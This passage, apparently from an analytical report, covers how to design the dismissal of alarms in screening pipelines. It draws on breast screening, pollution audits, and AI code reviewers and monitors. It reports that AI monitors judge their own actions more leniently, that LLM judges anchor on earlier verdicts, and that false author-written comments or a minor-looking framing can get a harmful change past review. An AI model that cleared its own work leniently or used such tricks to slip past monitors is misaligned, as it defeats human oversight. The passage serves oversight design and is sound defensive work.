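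The accuracy of that figure depends on how realistic the planted images are. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for images of bags but much higher for loose items in trays. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. The study did not test whether planting images helps screeners find real weapons.

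Another weakness of planted dangers is that they cover only what their designers thought of. Random audits are inefficient but can turn up a kind of danger nobody expected, so a pipeline needs both.

The test should also record why an alarm survived. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, compared their own AI reviewer with a commercial one on twelve code changes that contained real vulnerabilities. Each reviewer blocked ten, but the researchers' system correctly identified and documented the vulnerability in all ten, and the commercial reviewer did so in only four. The comparison favours the researchers' system, which had discovered these vulnerabilities in the first place. Still, a test that recorded only verdicts would have counted the commercial reviewer's other six blocks as successes, even though a programmer who fixed the problem it named would have left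 the vulnerability in place.

### How strong a defence has to be

Once an organisation can measure its errors, it can change its rules for dismissing alarms. Researchers have tested some of the possible rules, though rarely on their own. Others are supported only by reasoning.

| Design choice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A higher burden of proof for severe dangers | Reasoned only | More false alarms about severe dangers |
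| Checkable evidence for every dismissal | Tested with AI debaters, as part of a package | Rejects true explanations that nobody recorded |
| A separate check of reassuring claims | Tested; clear benefit for one of two AI models | Extra model calls |
| A different model or a blind reviewer | Bias tested in AI judges; mixed results in breast screening | A second reading with less context |
| Escalating disagreements | Partly tested | More work for whoever settles them |
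| Barring people with an interest in silence | Randomised trial in pollution audits, as part of a package | Higher pay, less local knowledge |
| Lowering priority instead of deleting | Reasoned only | A backlog that someone has to read |
| Letting whoever raised the alarm contest its dismissal | Reasoned, with supporting cases | Repeated arguments over the same alarm |

The burden of proof for dismissing an alarm should rise with severity, because the threshold p* falls as a missed danger becomes more harmful. In the running example, the initial odds that an alarm is real are about 1:17. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, dismissal makes sense only when the defence is at least 6 times as likely to arise for a harmless item as for a dangerous one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the required ratio rises to 60. "The user asked for a clean-up" is unlikely to meet that standard,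 because an assistant that deletes too much has usually received some such request. A recorded approval that names the exact branches might meet it.

No experiment has tested this rule on its own, although the system built by Tsegai and colleagues includes a version of it and missed few attacks. The rule also requires someone to rate how severe a danger is before knowing whether it is real, so an attacker who can make a severe attack look minor will face the lower burden.

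Requiring evidence that someone can check makes it harder for a persuasive but unsupported argument to win. Asking for a written reason is not enough, since some doctors typed nonsense into a box that asked for one. AI debaters who had to supply quotations helped their judge, but their other instructions may have contributed. Merely telling an AI auditor to quote the code before relying on a note had a weaker effect. Liu and Gao found that it raised the share of flaws detected under false assurances by 11 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

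The evidence should also be something a wrongdoer could not have written. Chen and colleagues treat everything the author of a code change controls as unverified, including comments, documentation and tests, because the author can write a comment describing a safeguard that does not exist. However, many harmless actions lack such evidence, so their alarms stay open under this rule.

A separate check of reassuring claims clearly helped one of Liu and Gao's two AI auditors. With the check, the other auditor's detection rate fell by 5 points when the claims were true, though that could have been chance. Deleting all reassuring claims was simpler, but it gave no protection against false ones and lowered detection by 10 points when the claims were true. A true reassurance evidently helps the auditor see what is missing elsewhere.

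### Who should dismiss an alarm

A model may be a poor choice to clear its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors judge the same action more leniently when it appears to be their own, and that the effect is largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. Using a different model removes that source of leniency, though models from different companies can still share blind spots.

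A second reviewer should also not know the first reviewer's verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that gave a low score from an earlier review. The earlier score was random, so it held no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.7 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. Neither asking the judge to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the note reduced the effect on scores.

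The researchers then gave models wrong labels for real company data that people had already classified. The labels prevented 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made and turned 10% of their correct judgements into errors. If a wrong "harmless" label has a similar effect on the next reviewer, a second review of dismissed alarms will miss many of the mistakes it is meant to catch.

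Breast screening provides a much larger test with people, but its results are less clear. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms two readers had examined. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 75% of the time if they could see the first verdict and 70% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the verdict made no difference. Second readers therefore seem to have copied alarms but not dismissals. Hiding the verdict had no clear effect on the number of cancers found, perhaps because all the centres sent disagreements to arbitration. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, which found a sensitivity of 83% with hidden verdicts and 76% with visible ones.

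Neither study randomly assigned readers to see or not see the verdict. In England, first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind to their verdict. First readers had no earlier verdict to react to, so the centres must have differed in other ways.

Seniority may matter as well. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. A junior analyst who sees that a senior colleague has cleared an alarm might clear it too.

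An independent second reading is expensive but can be worth the money. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that a second reader of 99,013 mammograms recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. That is about 6 needless recalls for each extra cancer, far below the 111 that European screening programmes seem willing to accept. However, finding each extra cancer took about 1,200 extra readings. Liu and Gao tried a cheaper substitute, in which the same model reached a verdict, then saw the analyser's notes and reconsidered. This made true notes slightly more useful but gave little protection against false ones.

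When two reviewers disagree, the safest rule is to keep the alarm open and pass it to someone else. Disagreement is a sign that a verdict is unstable. In *Jagged Judges*, it correlated more strongly with changes under pressure (0.59 on average) than inconsistency in a single model's repeated answers did (0.42). A team that can afford only one model could still use repetition as a weaker signal. The next reviewer may still decide a hard case wrongly, and the London arbitration panels dismissed most of the cancers that only the AI had flagged. Escalation also creates work. De Vries and colleagues estimate that a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.4 sends 36 more cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.8.

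People who benefit from silence should not decide whether an alarm is false. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Factories could buy an audit for less than the readings would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system. Under this system, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated 20% of their readings unannounced. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

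Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than the choice of people. Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the new system was responsible. An organisation that copied only the independent appointment, without the repeat checks, might see much less improvement. An independent outsider may also know less about the case.

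### What should happen to a dismissed alarm

Moving a dismissed alarm to the back of the queue instead of deleting it keeps a mistaken dismissal reversible and gives auditors something to sample. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches in a working pipeline. The benefit depends on someone reading the dismissed alarms, so an organisation should set aside time to read a fixed number of them, chosen at random. These readings can also serve as the audit. Reviewers should not see the low-priority label while they judge, because it may sway them as the earlier scores swayed the AI judges.

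This option is not available when an action takes effect as soon as the alarm is cleared. The pipeline can then only delay the action or make it reversible.

Whoever raised an alarm often knows something that the dismissal role overlooked, and is the only party with a reason to challenge the dismissal. European law gives users who report a post the right to do so, but a software detector cannot object, so the pipeline would need a person or another model to argue for its alarms. The evidence for allowing such challenges consists of cases such as the lcms2 bug, which the reviewers had wrongly voted to drop. However, a persistent objector can wear the judge down. A sensible limit would be one challenge per alarm, heard by a new judge, and only if the objector brings evidence that the dismissal did not consider.

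### Setting the role for two systems

One hypothetical system is a website's spam filter, and another is a monitor that guards a company's databases against commands that would destroy data. Both use the detector and dismissal role from the running example, with the same error rates and a perfect reviewer. The losses below are multiples of the loss from one false alarm, and all the inputs are invented.

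| | Spam filter | Database monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 comments a month | 100,000 commands a year |
| Real dangers among them | 500 | 10 |
| Cost of a miss | 5 | 10,000 |
| Threshold p* | 17% | 0.01% |
| False alarms the role clears | 722 | 7,599 |
| Real alarms the role loses | 71 | 1.4 |
| Net effect of binding dismissal | Saves 366 | Costs 6,651 |

Binding dismissal is a good choice for the spam filter. About 9% of the dismissed alarms are real, well below the 17% threshold, and a moderator can delete missed spam as soon as a reader reports it. Counting a missed alarm as five times as bad as a false one is reasonable here, though that ratio was too low for heart alarms in a hospital. Having a person reread all 793 dismissals would take more effort than it could justify, since losing the 71 real alarms is only as bad as raising 356 false ones.

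A monthly audit of 100 random dismissals is enough. If it finds 9 real alarms, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 16%, with the upper end just under the threshold. The website should keep repeating the audit because the balance depends on the amount of spam. If spam doubled to 10% of comments, the audit would find about 17 real alarms instead of 9. The role would then clear only 4.8 false alarms for each real one it lost, which is too few to justify keeping it.

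For the database monitor, the same role does more harm than good, even though it loses only one or two real alarms a year. The company could instead let it clear an alarm only when someone other than the requester has approved that exact command in advance. Suppose this still clears 60% of the false alarms, about 4,800 a year. The narrower role is then worthwhile if it loses fewer than 0.48 real alarms a year, about 5% of the real alarms the detector raises.

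Random audits could not confirm this, because the rule of three would require 30,000 clean dismissals, more than six years' worth. If 60 planted commands in a row produced no wrong dismissal, that would put the loss below 5%. Real attackers may be more careful than the people who design the planted commands, so the company would be wise to require 300 in a row, which would put the loss below 1%.

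That leaves about 3,200 alarms a year, or nine a day, including nearly all the real ones. The role can still argue that any of these alarms is false, but only as advice, and only after a reviewer has recorded a first opinion. The command does not run during the review, and the team that wants to run it has no vote.

The company also has to decide whether to pay for a second, blind reviewer and stop any command that either reviewer considers dangerous. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the real alarms. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99%, and the extra dangers they stop are worth about 8,500 false alarms a year. That justifies 3,200 extra readings, even if each reading costs as much as a false alarm. If the reviewers tend to miss the same alarms and together catch only 93%, the gain is worth about 2,800 false alarms, and at that cost the second reviewer isn't worth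 paying for. The company can estimate which case is closer to the truth by counting how often both reviewers miss the same planted command.
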